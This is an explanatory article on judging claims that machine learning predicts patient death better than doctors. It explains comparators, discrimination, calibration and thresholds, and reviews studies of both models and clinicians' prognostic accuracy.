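# Evaluating claims that machine learning predicts patient mortality better than doctors

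## What it means to predict death, and how predictions are scored

Mortality prediction means estimating how likely a patient is to die within a certain period. Doctors do this by judgement, and for decades they have also used published formulas. Machine learning models, which are programs that find patterns in large sets of past records, are a newer method, and news outlets often report that they predict death better than doctors do. For example, the headline of International Business Times' *AI Analyzes Cardiac MRI Scans in 3 Seconds* (November 2026) ended with "Slightly Outperforming Doctors at Predicting Patient Death Risk".

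According to the article's one-sentence summary, software measured the left-ventricular ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Those measurements predicted death slightly better than the measurements clinicians had made in routine care. On that description, nobody had asked the clinicians to predict who would die. Someone who reads only the headline will probably assume that cardiologists made such predictions from scans and were slightly less accurate than a computer.

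The comparator is what researchers compare a model's predictions with, which can be a simple rule, a published formula, another statistical model, or people. A study has a clinician baseline only if doctors or nurses made predictions. Many of the studies behind headlines that machine learning predicts death better than doctors have no such baseline.

### Why medicine predicts death

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) points out that prediction models mainly support decisions, such as whether to send a patient for more tests, watch for deterioration or start a treatment. Predictions of death inform different decisions in different parts of a hospital.

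In intensive care, patients are often unconscious and relatives speak for them. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Status Epilepticus*, which deals with prolonged seizures, favours predictors that clinicians are likely to consider when they counsel patients and their surrogates. Surgeons and cardiologists must decide whom to treat at all, since a procedure that saves one patient may kill a frailer one. In Cedars-Sinai's *New Artificial Intelligence Tool Predicts Mortality After Surgeries and Procedures*, Christine Albert, who chairs the Los Angeles hospital's cardiology department, put the question as "who are the right patients for the right procedure". In cancer care, a prognosis helps shape the treatment plan, according to *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods*.

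Near the end of life, a forecast of survival can determine what care a patient gets. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays for hospice care once doctors certify that a patient is likely to die within six months. Overestimating how long the patient will live delays that care, and underestimating it may end treatment early.

### What a prediction has to specify

"This patient is likely to die" is too vague to score as a prediction. In *Developing clinical prediction models*, Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024) ask developers to decide, before working with any data, which patients the model is for, what outcome it predicts, where it will run, who will use it and which decision it will inform.

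The first thing to establish is which population a model covers, because risk differs so much between groups. A model for everyone who enters a hospital has some easy cases, such as young patients with broken wrists, most of whom will live, while a model for intensive care patients has to distinguish levels of risk among very sick people.

A model may use only facts available at the moment of prediction. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, give the example of a model for surgeons to use before an operation to predict death within 28 days after it. Blood loss during surgery might improve the model's predictions a great deal, but the surgeon doesn't know it when deciding whether to operate.

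The prediction also needs a horizon, the period within which the death is to occur. Two predictions with different horizons predict different outcomes, even for the same patient on the same day. Efthimiou and colleagues note that researchers can record death after surgery as a yes or no at 30 or 60 days, or as survival time. They prefer survival time because it carries more information and works better for patients whom researchers followed only briefly.

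Last, a prediction can be a yes or no, or a probability. A doctor who says "she will not survive the month" has given a yes or no. A model usually gives a probability, such as 30%, and somebody then picks a threshold, the predicted risk above which the hospital flags a patient for action. A reader who sees only the resulting yes or no can't recover the probability. Riley and colleagues want researchers to choose the threshold before the analysis, in discussion with clinicians and patients, because the right threshold depends on what happens to the patients it flags.

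### How a model learns from past records

Developers start with patients whose outcomes they already know. In *Machine learning models in electronic health records can outperform conventional survival models* (2018), Steele, Denaxas and colleagues used data on more than 80,000 patients with coronary artery disease. The data came from CALIBER, a research programme that links English records from general practices, hospitals, a heart attack register and death registrations. For each patient, they had facts from before a starting date, such as diagnoses, test results and prescriptions, and they knew whether and when the patient later died. One version of the data had 27 facts per patient, chosen by experts, and another had 586.

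Training means letting a computer search for the link between those facts and the deaths. In logistic regression, a standard statistical method, the link has a fixed form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the patient's risk of death, each x is a fact such as age or blood pressure, and each b is a weight. The computer picks the weights that make the predicted risks fit the recorded deaths as closely as possible. More flexible methods don't assume a fixed formula. A random forest, for instance, builds hundreds or thousands of decision trees and averages their predictions. Each tree sorts patients into smaller and smaller groups, using one fact at a time.

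A model with many weights, trained on few patients, can learn chance patterns in its training data, which statisticians call overfitting. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, demonstrated this with a trial's records of 20,207 patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days of an injury. They gave their models four real predictors and ten columns of pure noise, and trained them on samples of 200 to 10,000 patients. They scored each model by its AUROC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on all the records scored 0.815. When the small-sample models were tested on the same patients they had learned from, their scores ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and were on average far too high.

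Researchers score a model on a test set of patients who were not in the training set. Steele and colleagues split their cohort at random, using two thirds for training and one third for testing. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues generally advise against random splits and recommend developing the model on all the data, then estimating its performance by resampling, which repeats the whole training procedure many times on different selections of the patients. Splitting a small cohort leaves both parts too small, while in a very large one the test patients add little because they come from the same source as the training patients. Researchers can also repeat a random split until they get a flattering result.

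### Risk scores

A risk score is a short published formula that turns a few patient facts into points or a probability. Many began as regression models whose weights the developers rounded to whole numbers, so that a nurse or doctor could add them up at the bedside. Four names come up again and again in this field:

- **APACHE** (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) combines age, long-term illness and the worst vital signs and blood results from the first day in intensive care to estimate the risk of dying in hospital.
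- **SOFA** (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) gives zero to four points for the failure of each of six organ systems; its designers meant it to describe how ill a patient is, but researchers often use it to predict death.
- **Early warning scores** add up points for abnormal breathing, pulse, blood pressure and other bedside observations, so that ward staff notice when a patient is getting worse.
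- **The Revised Cardiac Risk Index** counts six risk factors, among them heart failure and earlier stroke, to estimate the chance of a major heart complication after surgery other than heart surgery.

The last of these was designed to predict heart complications, so a model trained on deaths has an advantage when both are used to predict deaths. News reports seldom mention this. HealthDay's *AI that uses ECG heart data was highly predictive of who'd survive* (2023) reported that an algorithm "beat the standard index doctors now use". That index is a formula, so the result doesn't show that the algorithm predicts better than doctors.

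### Scoring one model on 100 patients

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) discusses 32 measures for scoring predictions, but papers and press releases mostly report a handful of them. A small invented example is enough to define these. Suppose a model predicts death within 30 days for 100 patients, and 10 of them die. The base rate, the share of patients who have the outcome, is 10%.

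| Predicted risk of death | Patients | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 5% | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| 2% | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| All patients | 100 | 10 | 90 |

If the hospital sets the threshold at 10%, it flags the 30 patients in the top two rows. Eight of them die and 22 survive.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of the patients who died that the model flagged: 8 of 10, or 80%.
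- **Specificity** is the share of the survivors that the model left alone: 68 of 90, or 76%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who went on to die: 8 of 30, or 27%.

The model flags four in five of the patients who die, but nearly three in four of its 30 flags are false alarms. Sensitivity is calculated among the patients who died, whereas positive predictive value is calculated among those flagged, which is the group a doctor has to assess when an alarm appears.

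All three figures change with the threshold. At 30%, the hospital flags only the ten patients in the top row. Sensitivity falls to 40%, specificity rises to 93%, and positive predictive value rises to 40%. Which threshold is better depends on what the hospital does after flagging a patient. A false alarm does little harm if a doctor only asks the patient about their wishes, but the patient may die if it leads the hospital to cancel an operation.

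The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. The example has 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. The patient who died had the higher predicted risk in 657 pairs, the survivor did in 87, and the two were tied in 156. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (657 + 78) / 900, or 0.82. It would be a mistake to read this as "right about 82% of patients", because the AUROC is calculated from pairs of patients.

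The C-index extends the idea to survival time. It is the share of comparable pairs that the model orders correctly, where a pair is comparable if the records make clear which patient died first. If one patient died on day 3 and another on day 20, the AUROC for 30-day death excludes the pair because both died. The C-index includes it and counts it as correct if the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died on day 3. In the example, ten deaths on ten different days would add 45 pairs to the 900. A patient who drops out of follow-up on day 10 can't be paired with one who died on day 20, because nobody knows which of them died first.

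### Perfect ranking, wrong risks

The AUROC and the C-index both measure discrimination, which is how well predictions rank patients who die above those who survive. Calibration is a separate quality, which is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have the event. The invented model's predictions match the observed rates exactly, since 4 of the 20 patients at 20% died, as did 1 of the 50 patients at 2%.

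Doubling every risk in the table, to 80%, 40%, 10% and 4%, keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.82. But the risks now add up to 20 expected deaths when only 10 occurred, and a hospital that acts on risks above 30% will flag 30 patients instead of 10.

A more extreme model gives a risk of 90% to each of the ten patients who die and 60% to each of the 90 who live. It puts all 900 pairs in the right order, so its AUROC is 1. But its predicted risks add up to 63 expected deaths among the 100 patients, and a doctor who trusted it would tell the 90 patients who will live that they are more likely than not to die within the month. A model that gives every patient a 10% risk has the opposite problem. It predicts the correct total number of deaths but can't distinguish between patients, so its AUROC is 0.5.

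Milder versions of the first fault are common in practice. Van Calster and colleagues describe how a model trained where a disease is common may overstate risk where it is rarer. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, warns that such a model will mislead anyone making a decision that depends on absolute risk. Researchers often don't check calibration. In *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, a review of the ward scores, 82% of the articles that tested a score on new data reported discrimination, and only 18% reported any assessment of calibration.

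### The order of checks

An AUROC is therefore a poor place to start on a headline about AI and doctors. It makes sense to begin with the comparator, because if no doctor made a prediction, no accuracy figure can show that the model beat one. The remaining checks follow from there:

1. What did the researchers compare the model with, and did any clinician give a prediction?
2. How well do doctors predict this kind of death in the first place?
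3. If the study is a head-to-head comparison, in which clinicians and a model predict the same outcome for the same patients, did both sides have the same information at the same moment?
4. Did the records contain leakage, meaning information that would not be available when the prediction is needed?
5. What do the accuracy figures mean at this base rate and this threshold?
6. Do the predicted risks match the observed rates, and would acting on them lead to better decisions?
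7. Does the model pass external validation, a test on patients from a place that did not supply its training data, and do patients fare better in a trial when doctors use it?
8. Does the paper contain spin, wording that makes the findings look stronger than the design and results allow?
9. What changed on the way from the paper to the press release and the headline?

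## Finding out what the model was compared with

Researchers usually name their comparator in the abstract, the methods section and the main table of results. A reader can check all three in a few minutes without knowing any statistics.

In the abstract, the comparator tends to follow a phrase such as "compared to", "versus" or "outperformed". In their study of coronary artery disease, Steele and colleagues report their best model's score and then that of "a traditional Cox model comprising 27 expert-selected variables". A Cox model is a form of regression for survival time, so they compared one statistical model with another.

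The methods section shows whether doctors made predictions. Researchers who collect forecasts from doctors have to describe how many took part, what they could see about each patient and what question they answered. A paper with no such description almost certainly has no clinician baseline. The reader needs to know whether clinicians estimated patients' chance of dying, because a paper may mention them only as the source of diagnoses, measurements or the notes that the model learned from.

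The results table normally has a row for each method compared. *Development and validation of machine learning nomograms for predicting mortality*, a study of heart valve surgery, has a table comparing five methods in pairs. Three are machine learning methods built from decision trees (extra trees, random forest and XGBoost), one is logistic regression, and one is EuroSCORE II, a published risk score for heart surgery. The table doesn't include surgeons' predictions, so it can't show that any of the five predicts death better than a surgeon.

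Many papers use several comparators, and a model may beat some of them and not others. It helps to write down the result for each one before rereading the headline claim, which may be based on the weakest comparator.

### What a better result shows

The comparators below run from none at all to the only one that can support a headline about doctors' predictions.

| Comparator | What it shows if the model does better | What remains unknown |
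|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, since there is nothing to beat | Whether a simpler method would do as well |
| Age alone | Other facts about the patient add something to age | Whether a standard risk score adds as much |
| A risk score | The model ranks these patients better than the formula | Whether the gain comes from the method, from extra facts or from training on similar patients |
| A regression with expert-chosen variables | New data or a new method improved on conventional modelling | Which of the two did it |
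| Doctors' measurements | The software's measurements have a closer link with survival | How well the doctors would have predicted death |
| Doctors' predictions | The model predicted better than those doctors, for those patients | Whether both sides had the same information, and whether other doctors would do better |

Many studies don't compare the model with anything. *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* covered 196 studies and found that machine learning improved predictive performance in every type of cancer except cervical cancer. But it also found that the studies did not consistently compare machine learning with conventional survival models. Even a model with an AUROC of 0.85 might predict little better than the patient's age and tumour stage alone.

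Age is a useful comparator because using it requires no expense or skill. In a cohort that includes both 45-year-olds and 90-year-olds, ranking patients by age will put most pairs in the right order. A model's score is much more informative when the reader also knows the score from age alone.

Some studies compare a model's predictions with doctors' own. BioWorld's *Geisinger AI accurately predicts mortality risk* describes an algorithm from Geisinger, an American health system, that used ultrasound videos of the heart to predict death within a year. It was more accurate than three of four expert cardiologists. Only this kind of comparison provides direct evidence about whether AI predicts better than doctors, but four cardiologists are a very small sample of the profession.

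### The case for risk scores

A study that compares a model with a formula rather than with doctors is still worth considering, because hospitals use these formulas. According to *Performance, Recalibration, and Implementation of In-Hospital Mortality Prediction Models for Myocardial Infarction*, the GRACE score is one of the most widely used in the world for acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and unstable angina. A comparison with GRACE is directly relevant to a hospital that already calculates the score for every such patient and has to decide whether to replace it. A comparison with a panel of cardiologists would be directly relevant to that decision only if the hospital were considering using a panel.

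A formula is also easier to test fairly, because every research team that enters the same facts gets the same answer, whereas a second group of doctors may predict better or worse than the first.

Some new models do well by this standard. *A machine learning model for early risk stratification of 28-day mortality* describes a model that uses six facts available at or shortly after admission for a heart attack. In patients from outside the development data, it had a higher AUROC than four established scores, including GRACE and its successor GRACE 2.0. A model that ranks patients better with fewer inputs is worth a hospital's attention, even though the comparison didn't include doctors.

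However, a risk score can perform much better in one group of patients than in another. *Performance, Recalibration, and Implementation* brings together studies in which GRACE had an AUROC of 0.926 in a Chinese cohort with acute coronary syndrome, 0.896 in a Thai registry and only 0.754 among heart attack patients with end-stage kidney disease. A new model with an AUROC of 0.85 would look much better than GRACE if compared with the last figure and clearly worse if compared with the first. The comparison is informative only if the researchers tested the model and the score on the same patients.

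Even then, the new model often has an advantage, because its developers trained it on patients like those in the test, while the score's weights came from other hospitals and sometimes from another decade. The valve surgery study shows how large this advantage can be. For death in hospital, EuroSCORE II had an AUROC of 0.734, and the best machine learning model, extra trees, had 0.858. But logistic regression, which the researchers had fitted to their own data, reached 0.837. Ordinary regression therefore accounted for 0.103 of the 0.124 difference between machine learning and the published score.

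The statistical tests in that study are another reason for caution. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models really ranked patients equally well. For extra trees against EuroSCORE II it was 0.044, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and the researchers had run ten such tests. For extra trees against logistic regression it was 0.426, which is not good evidence that the machine learning model was better than regression.

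A reader can't link two separate studies to conclude that a model predicts mortality better than doctors. Suppose a model outperforms a risk score in one hospital, and the score outperforms doctors in another. It doesn't follow that the model would outperform doctors, because the patients differ and so does the information available for each prediction.

### Eight more pairs in a thousand

The study by Steele and colleagues shows how much depends on the comparator. News reports presented it as AI beating doctors at predicting death. Of the 82,197 patients, 18,930 died during follow-up, and the researchers asked no doctor to predict anything. Their stated reference was a Cox model, which has this form:

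rate of death at time t = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ)

The first term, h₀(t), is a baseline rate that all patients share. The second raises or lowers that rate according to facts about each patient, such as age, smoking and heart failure. If any of the 27 facts used in the reference model was missing for a patient, the researchers estimated it statistically.

The model that did best was also a Cox regression. The researchers offered it 586 variables, which they had gathered largely by taking the most complete columns from tables of diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and procedures. To limit overfitting, they used an elastic net, which chooses the weights that minimise

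misfit to the data + λ[α Σ|b| + ½(1 − α) Σb²]

The part after the plus sign is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. The sum of absolute values, Σ|b|, pushes the weights of unhelpful variables to zero, while the sum of squares shrinks weights without removing them. α sets the mix of the two. The researchers tried different settings on the training data and ended with a model that kept 270 of the 586 variables.

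They scored the models by C-index, which the table below also gives as correctly ordered pairs per 1,000.

| Model | Variables | C-index | Pairs in the right order, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Age alone | 1 | 0.74 | 740 |
| Cox model with expert-chosen variables | 27 | 0.793 | 793 |
| Random forest on the wider data | 98 kept | 0.797 | 797 |
| Elastic-net Cox model on the wider data | 270 kept | 0.801 | 801 |

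Age alone improves on guessing by 240 pairs. The 27 expert-chosen variables, which include age, add another 53, and the elastic net adds 8 more. So age alone provides about 80% of the best model's advantage over guessing. The elastic net's gain is probably not due to chance in the test sample, because the 95% confidence intervals of the two Cox models (0.791 to 0.794, and 0.799 to 0.802) don't overlap, but it is small for more than 500 extra variables.

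The winning model differed from the reference in both data and method, and the other models help to separate the effects of the two. When the researchers gave a random forest the same 27 variables, it ranked patients about as well as the best Cox models but its risks were less well calibrated, so the more flexible method gained nothing on the same data. On the wider data, a random forest did badly with all the variables, and reached 0.797 only after the researchers ranked them by how strongly each was linked to survival and kept the top 98. An ordinary Cox model with 155 variables from the wider data performed about as well as the others.

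This suggests that the gain came from having more data and a good way to discard most of it. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because the researchers did not report an elastic net for the 27 variables alone. The results don't support the idea that a more flexible kind of machine learning found patterns that regression had missed. The random forest could fit curves and interactions automatically, but a regression still beat it by four pairs in 1,000.

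The paper's title says only that machine learning models "can outperform conventional survival models", which is accurate. The paper also has a practical finding that the headlines omitted. Choosing and preparing 27 variables takes experts a lot of time, and the researchers showed that a largely automatic procedure could do slightly better without that work. Nobody knows how many of the same 1,000 pairs a cardiologist would put in the right order; it could be 700 or 850.

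### When doctors supply a measurement

The cardiac MRI study reported in the news in November 2026 is harder to classify because clinicians did contribute something. Researchers from City St George's, University of London, and University College London published it in The Lancet Digital Health. According to International Business Times, they used scans from 27,382 consecutive patients in Britain and the United States who were being tested for known or suspected heart disease. Median follow-up was 5.6 years, and 3,458 patients died.

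Each patient had two ejection fraction values. One came from the report a clinician wrote as part of normal care, and the other came from software that traced the outline of the ventricle without human correction. The researchers then put each set of values into a statistical model of survival to see which was more closely linked to who died and when.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Cardiac MRI Beats Clinicians at Predicting Mortality*, reports that a model using ejection fraction alone had a C-index of 0.669 with the software's values and 0.637 with the clinicians', a gap of about 32 pairs of patients in 1,000. Adding age and sex to the model raised the figures to 0.781 and 0.777 and narrowed the gap to 4 pairs. Yesil, a doctor who runs a health AI company, says such a small gain will rarely move a patient from one risk group to another.

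In this comparison, a statistical model made the predictions on both sides, and the only difference was whether clinicians or software had measured the heart. It therefore did not test whether software predicts death better than doctors do. A doctor predicting whether a patient would live another five years would be unlikely to rely on one measurement and ignore the patient's age. Adding age and sex to the clinicians' measurements improved the ranking by 140 pairs in 1,000, which is 35 times the gap that remained between the clinicians and the software.

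The study is still informative about measurement. Nobody knows the true ejection fraction of a living patient's heart, so researchers can't count each side's errors. Survival offers an indirect test, since random error in a measurement usually weakens its link with later events. The software did well on that test. Yesil reports that adding its values to a model that already had the clinicians' values improved the fit a great deal (a chi-squared statistic of 168, where larger means more improvement). Adding the clinicians' values to a model that already had the software's improved the fit only slightly (7.5), which means they held very little information about survival that the software's values lacked.

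George Joy, the lead author, said in O'Sullivan (2026), *AI could improve doctors' ability to predict survival using heart scans*, that the AI's measurement was "slightly more strongly linked to how long patients survive" than the doctors', and called the improvement small. Joy put as much weight on speed, because the software needed about three seconds per patient, against roughly 13 minutes for an expert in the team's earlier work. The software also made errors in about 1% of patients, so Joy wants a clinician to review every result. These findings support letting software take the first measurement, whether or not cardiologists are good at forecasting death.

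### Does machine learning beat ordinary regression?

Researchers have argued for years over whether machine learning predicts better than older statistical methods, partly because they disagree about which methods count as machine learning. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, reserve the term for methods that learn directly and automatically from data, such as random forests and neural networks. They class the elastic net, the best-performing model in the coronary artery disease study, as regression rather than machine learning.

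They searched for papers from January 2016 to August 2017 that had built both a logistic regression and a machine learning model for the same medical prediction, and found 71. These contained 282 comparisons with usable AUROCs. The reviewers then looked for five signs of an unfair comparison:

- the researchers had tested a model in a biased or unclear way, for example by tuning it on data that included the test patients;
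- they had selected variables in advance for only one side;
- they had prepared continuous facts, such as blood pressure, differently for the two sides;
- they had offered the two sides different variables;
- they had corrected for the rarity of the outcome on only one side.

A comparison counted as having a low risk of bias only if it had none of the five problems. To average the results, the reviewers converted each AUROC to a logit, log(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)), because an AUROC can't go above 1 and a gain from 0.95 to 0.97 is harder to achieve than one from 0.60 to 0.62. In the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, machine learning scored 0.34 higher than regression on this scale on average, which is roughly the difference between an AUROC of 0.75 and one of 0.81. In the 145 low-risk comparisons, the average difference was 0.00.

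That is strong evidence that poor methods had inflated the apparent advantage of machine learning, but weaker evidence that the two approaches are equal, since the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.18. If regression scored 0.75, machine learning could have averaged between 0.71 and 0.78. The review is also old. Of the 26 studies that used neural networks, 22 had only a single hidden layer in their networks, which is tiny by current standards, and the median study had only 1,250 patients.

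Later reviews have not clearly shown whether machine learning models or conventional ones predict better. Aerts, Rosengren and colleagues (2026), in *Development of tools for all-cause mortality prediction in heart failure patients*, collected 56 studies published between 2009 and the start of 2026. For deaths within one to six months, machine learning models scored higher on average, and the main ranges of the two groups did not overlap. For longer horizons, the ranges overlapped heavily. But the short-term result rests on about 15 machine learning studies and only two conventional ones, based on the percentages in the review.

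There are other reasons not to rely on the short-term result. Aerts and colleagues compared scores from different studies, so the two groups of models predicted death for different patients. They took the best model from each paper, and only 23% of the studies had tested a model on patients from elsewhere. They also classed logistic regression as machine learning when the original researchers had presented it that way, so it appears in both groups. They say themselves that differences in the number and design of the studies limit what this result can show.

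Reviews in other areas of medicine disagree. *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction*, which covers disease risk rather than death, pooled 14 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.75 for regression and 0.76 for machine learning, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Predictive performance of machine learning models* (2026), a review of models for patients with acute ischaemic stroke, found a clear advantage for machine learning, with an AUROC of 0.85 for random forests and 0.75 for logistic regression. The stroke reviewers warn that results varied widely with study design, year of publication and algorithm, so a pooled average may partly reflect which studies used random forests.

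Research on heart attacks shows how machine learning's apparent advantage can change with the comparator. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role in the Diagnosis and Prediction*, a 2025 review, describes a random forest that predicted death within 30 days better than the GRACE score, with an AUROC of 0.804 against 0.764 in a British register of 22,963 patients. It also describes a larger study, in which researchers trained several models on 564,918 patients and tested them on another 190,484. The machine learning models ranked patients by risk no better than logistic regression did, although two of them gave better calibrated risks. A newspaper could have reported the first study as AI beating the standard method, and probably would not have reported the second.

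To isolate the effect of the method, researchers have to change only the method and keep the patients and variables the same. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine learning redevelopment of GRACE, ACEF, and TIMI scores for 6-month mortality* that claims for machine learning often come from studies with differing datasets and model structures. They set out to rebuild three existing heart scores with machine learning, which is closer to a fair test than comparing a new model that uses hundreds of variables with an old score that uses eight.

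When a model predicts from tables of ordinary clinical facts, a large win over a well-made regression is therefore a reason to recheck the methods. This doesn't apply equally to scans and other raw signals. Christodoulou and colleagues excluded models that made predictions for individual images or signals, and a regression can't use an ultrasound video until a person or another program has turned it into numbers. If machine learning has a large advantage anywhere in this field, it is more likely to be with raw signals than with tables of ages, diagnoses and blood tests.

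## How well doctors predict death

A model that predicts death more accurately than a risk score is probably also more accurate than doctors if they do no better than the score, but it may not be if they do better. Evidence on how doctors compare with risk scores varies between areas of medicine, and the debate began before hospitals used computers.

### Clinical versus statistical prediction

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts mentally. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines them the same way every time. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as which prisoners would break parole. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic)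 Prediction Procedures* that statistical prediction did at least as well as the experts in every study.

William Grove and colleagues later pooled the results of 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. Their meta-analysis, published in full in 2000, covered health and human behaviour, with subjects ranging from medical prognosis to success in job training. They counted a study as favouring one side if the gap in accuracy was at least as large as the difference between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. By that standard, formulas did better in 64 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and the other 64 showed no real difference. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used, and more.

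Recht (2025) argues in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that formulas win such contests almost by definition, because researchers fix the facts in advance and score predictions on average. An invented group of ten patients shows why. All ten have the same recorded facts, and three of them die. Suppose the error of each prediction is the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with death as 1 and survival as 0. If every patient gets the same risk p, the average error is

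0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p²

Suppose ten patients have the same recorded facts and three of them die. A forecast that gives all ten the same risk has the smallest average squared error, 0.21, when that risk is 30%, the group's actual death rate. A formula fitted to enough similar patients will give a risk close to 30%. A doctor who knows only the recorded facts can't tell the ten patients apart, so the doctor can beat the formula only by luck.

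Doctors can do better than the formula if they notice something it leaves out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Suppose a doctor sees that five of the patients in the invented group are struggling to breathe, and all three deaths occur among those five. Predicting a 60% chance of death for those five and 0% for the others cuts the average error from 0.21 to 0.12.

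A doctor at the bedside sees a great deal that a ten-item score omits, and the score's weights may come from a different kind of hospital. Grove and Meehl's count suggests that experts seldom gain enough from such extra information to predict better than a formula, but the studies they counted covered many subjects besides death.

### Patients near the end of life

Much of the evidence that doctors predict death badly comes from hospice and palliative care. Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, telephoned doctors who had just referred patients to five hospice programmes in Chicago and asked how long each patient would live. They got estimates from 343 doctors for 468 patients, whose median survival was 24 days. They counted a prediction as accurate if the patient lived between 0.67 and 1.33 times as long as predicted.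 By this definition, 20% of predictions were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic.

The study found that doctors overestimated survival by an average factor of 5.3. This figure is the average of each patient's ratio of predicted to actual survival, so patients who died within days have a large effect on it. If a doctor predicts 30 days and the patient lives for two, the ratio is 15. The study's median prediction was 77 days, about three times the median survival, according to *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016), which included the study.

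White, Reid and colleagues reviewed 42 studies with more than 12,000 clinician estimates of survival. When clinicians chose from a list of periods, such as less or more than four weeks, they were right 23% to 78% of the time, depending on the study. The reviewers did not calculate an average because the studies differed so much. In three studies, clinicians estimated the probability that a patient would live six months, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.78. Clinicians with these scores could still make large errors about survival time, because the AUROC measures only how well they rank patients by risk.

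Doctors are more reliable when they say that death is very close, but they miss most such deaths. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* covers 1,833 people with incurable cancer. Of the patients whom doctors expected to die within a week, 77% did, but doctors had predicted only 37% of the deaths within a week.

*Combined Use of Clinician Prediction of Survival and the Palliative Prognostic Index* (November 2026) found a similar weakness in an acute hospital. Of 113 patients with advanced cancer who died during their stay, doctors had expected 69 to live more than three weeks. A short risk score, the Palliative Prognostic Index, put 40 of those 69 above its threshold for death within three weeks. These figures leave out the patients who went home, so they don't show how many false alarms the score would raise.

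Many clinicians use a simpler test called the surprise question, asking themselves whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a year. *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* (Gupta, Burgess and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies of 56 groups of patients, totaling 68,829 people, and found a sensitivity of 69%, meaning that clinicians identified about seven in ten of the patients who died. An earlier meta-analysis, cited in *Timely community palliative and end-of-life care*, put the positive predictive value at 37%, meaning that most of the patients clinicians identified survived.

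That is a poor result only if "I would not be surprised" means "I expect this patient to die". A doctor might reasonably say they would not be surprised if a patient with a 30% risk of death died. The question is meant to identify people who may need palliative care, so a study that treats the answers as forecasts of death will make doctors look worse at prediction than they are.

### Hospital wards and surgery

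Doctors did much better in SUPPORT, a large American study of seriously ill adults in five teaching hospitals. In *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, Knaus, Harrell and colleagues (1995) built a model of 180-day survival from 4,301 patients and tested it on another 4,028. They interviewed the patients' doctors on the third day of the study, the same day they recorded the measurements for the model. The model had an AUROC of 0.78. The doctors ranked patients equally well, though their risk estimates were slightly less well calibrated. Combining their estimates with the model's raised the AUROC to 0.82.

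In *Commentary (Zhong/Lynn): Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, Zhong and Lynn used the same data to challenge the view that doctors are generally too optimistic. For 1,757 patients with advanced cancer, the average estimate of the chance of survival from 484 doctors was almost identical to the actual rate at both two and six months. Zhong and Lynn suggest that doctors may do better when asked for the risk of death by a certain date instead of the date of death. The hospice patients were also much closer to death, so an error of a few days was proportionally large.

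Surgeons tend to overestimate the risk of death, which hospice doctors tend to underestimate. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies, nine of which asked surgeons directly about death after an operation. The surgeons' AUROCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. In five of the six studies with usable data, they overestimated the risk of death by about 50% to 120%.

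In all nine studies, at least one scoring tool ranked patients better than the surgeons did. Most of the gaps were small, such as 0.75 against 0.73 and 0.74 against 0.71. Trying several tools also made it easier to find one that beat the surgeons, and one team tested its tool on the same patients it had used to build it. Still, these studies provide no evidence that surgeons rank patients better than scoring tools do.

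### Intensive care

The strongest evidence for doctors' predictions comes from intensive care. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (Sinuff, Adhikari and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 12 observational studies that compared doctors' predictions with those of scoring systems during a patient's first 24 hours in the unit. In the seven studies whose results could be pooled, doctors had a pooled AUROC of 0.85 and scoring systems had 0.63.

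The difference looks smaller in the full set of studies. The reviewers calculated diagnostic odds ratios, which divide the odds of a "will die" prediction among patients who died by the same odds among survivors. The doctors' ratio was about 5.5 times that of the scores in the seven studies, but 1.9 times across all 12. The reviewers called the accuracy of both doctors and scores moderate and thought neither was much use for decisions on the first day.

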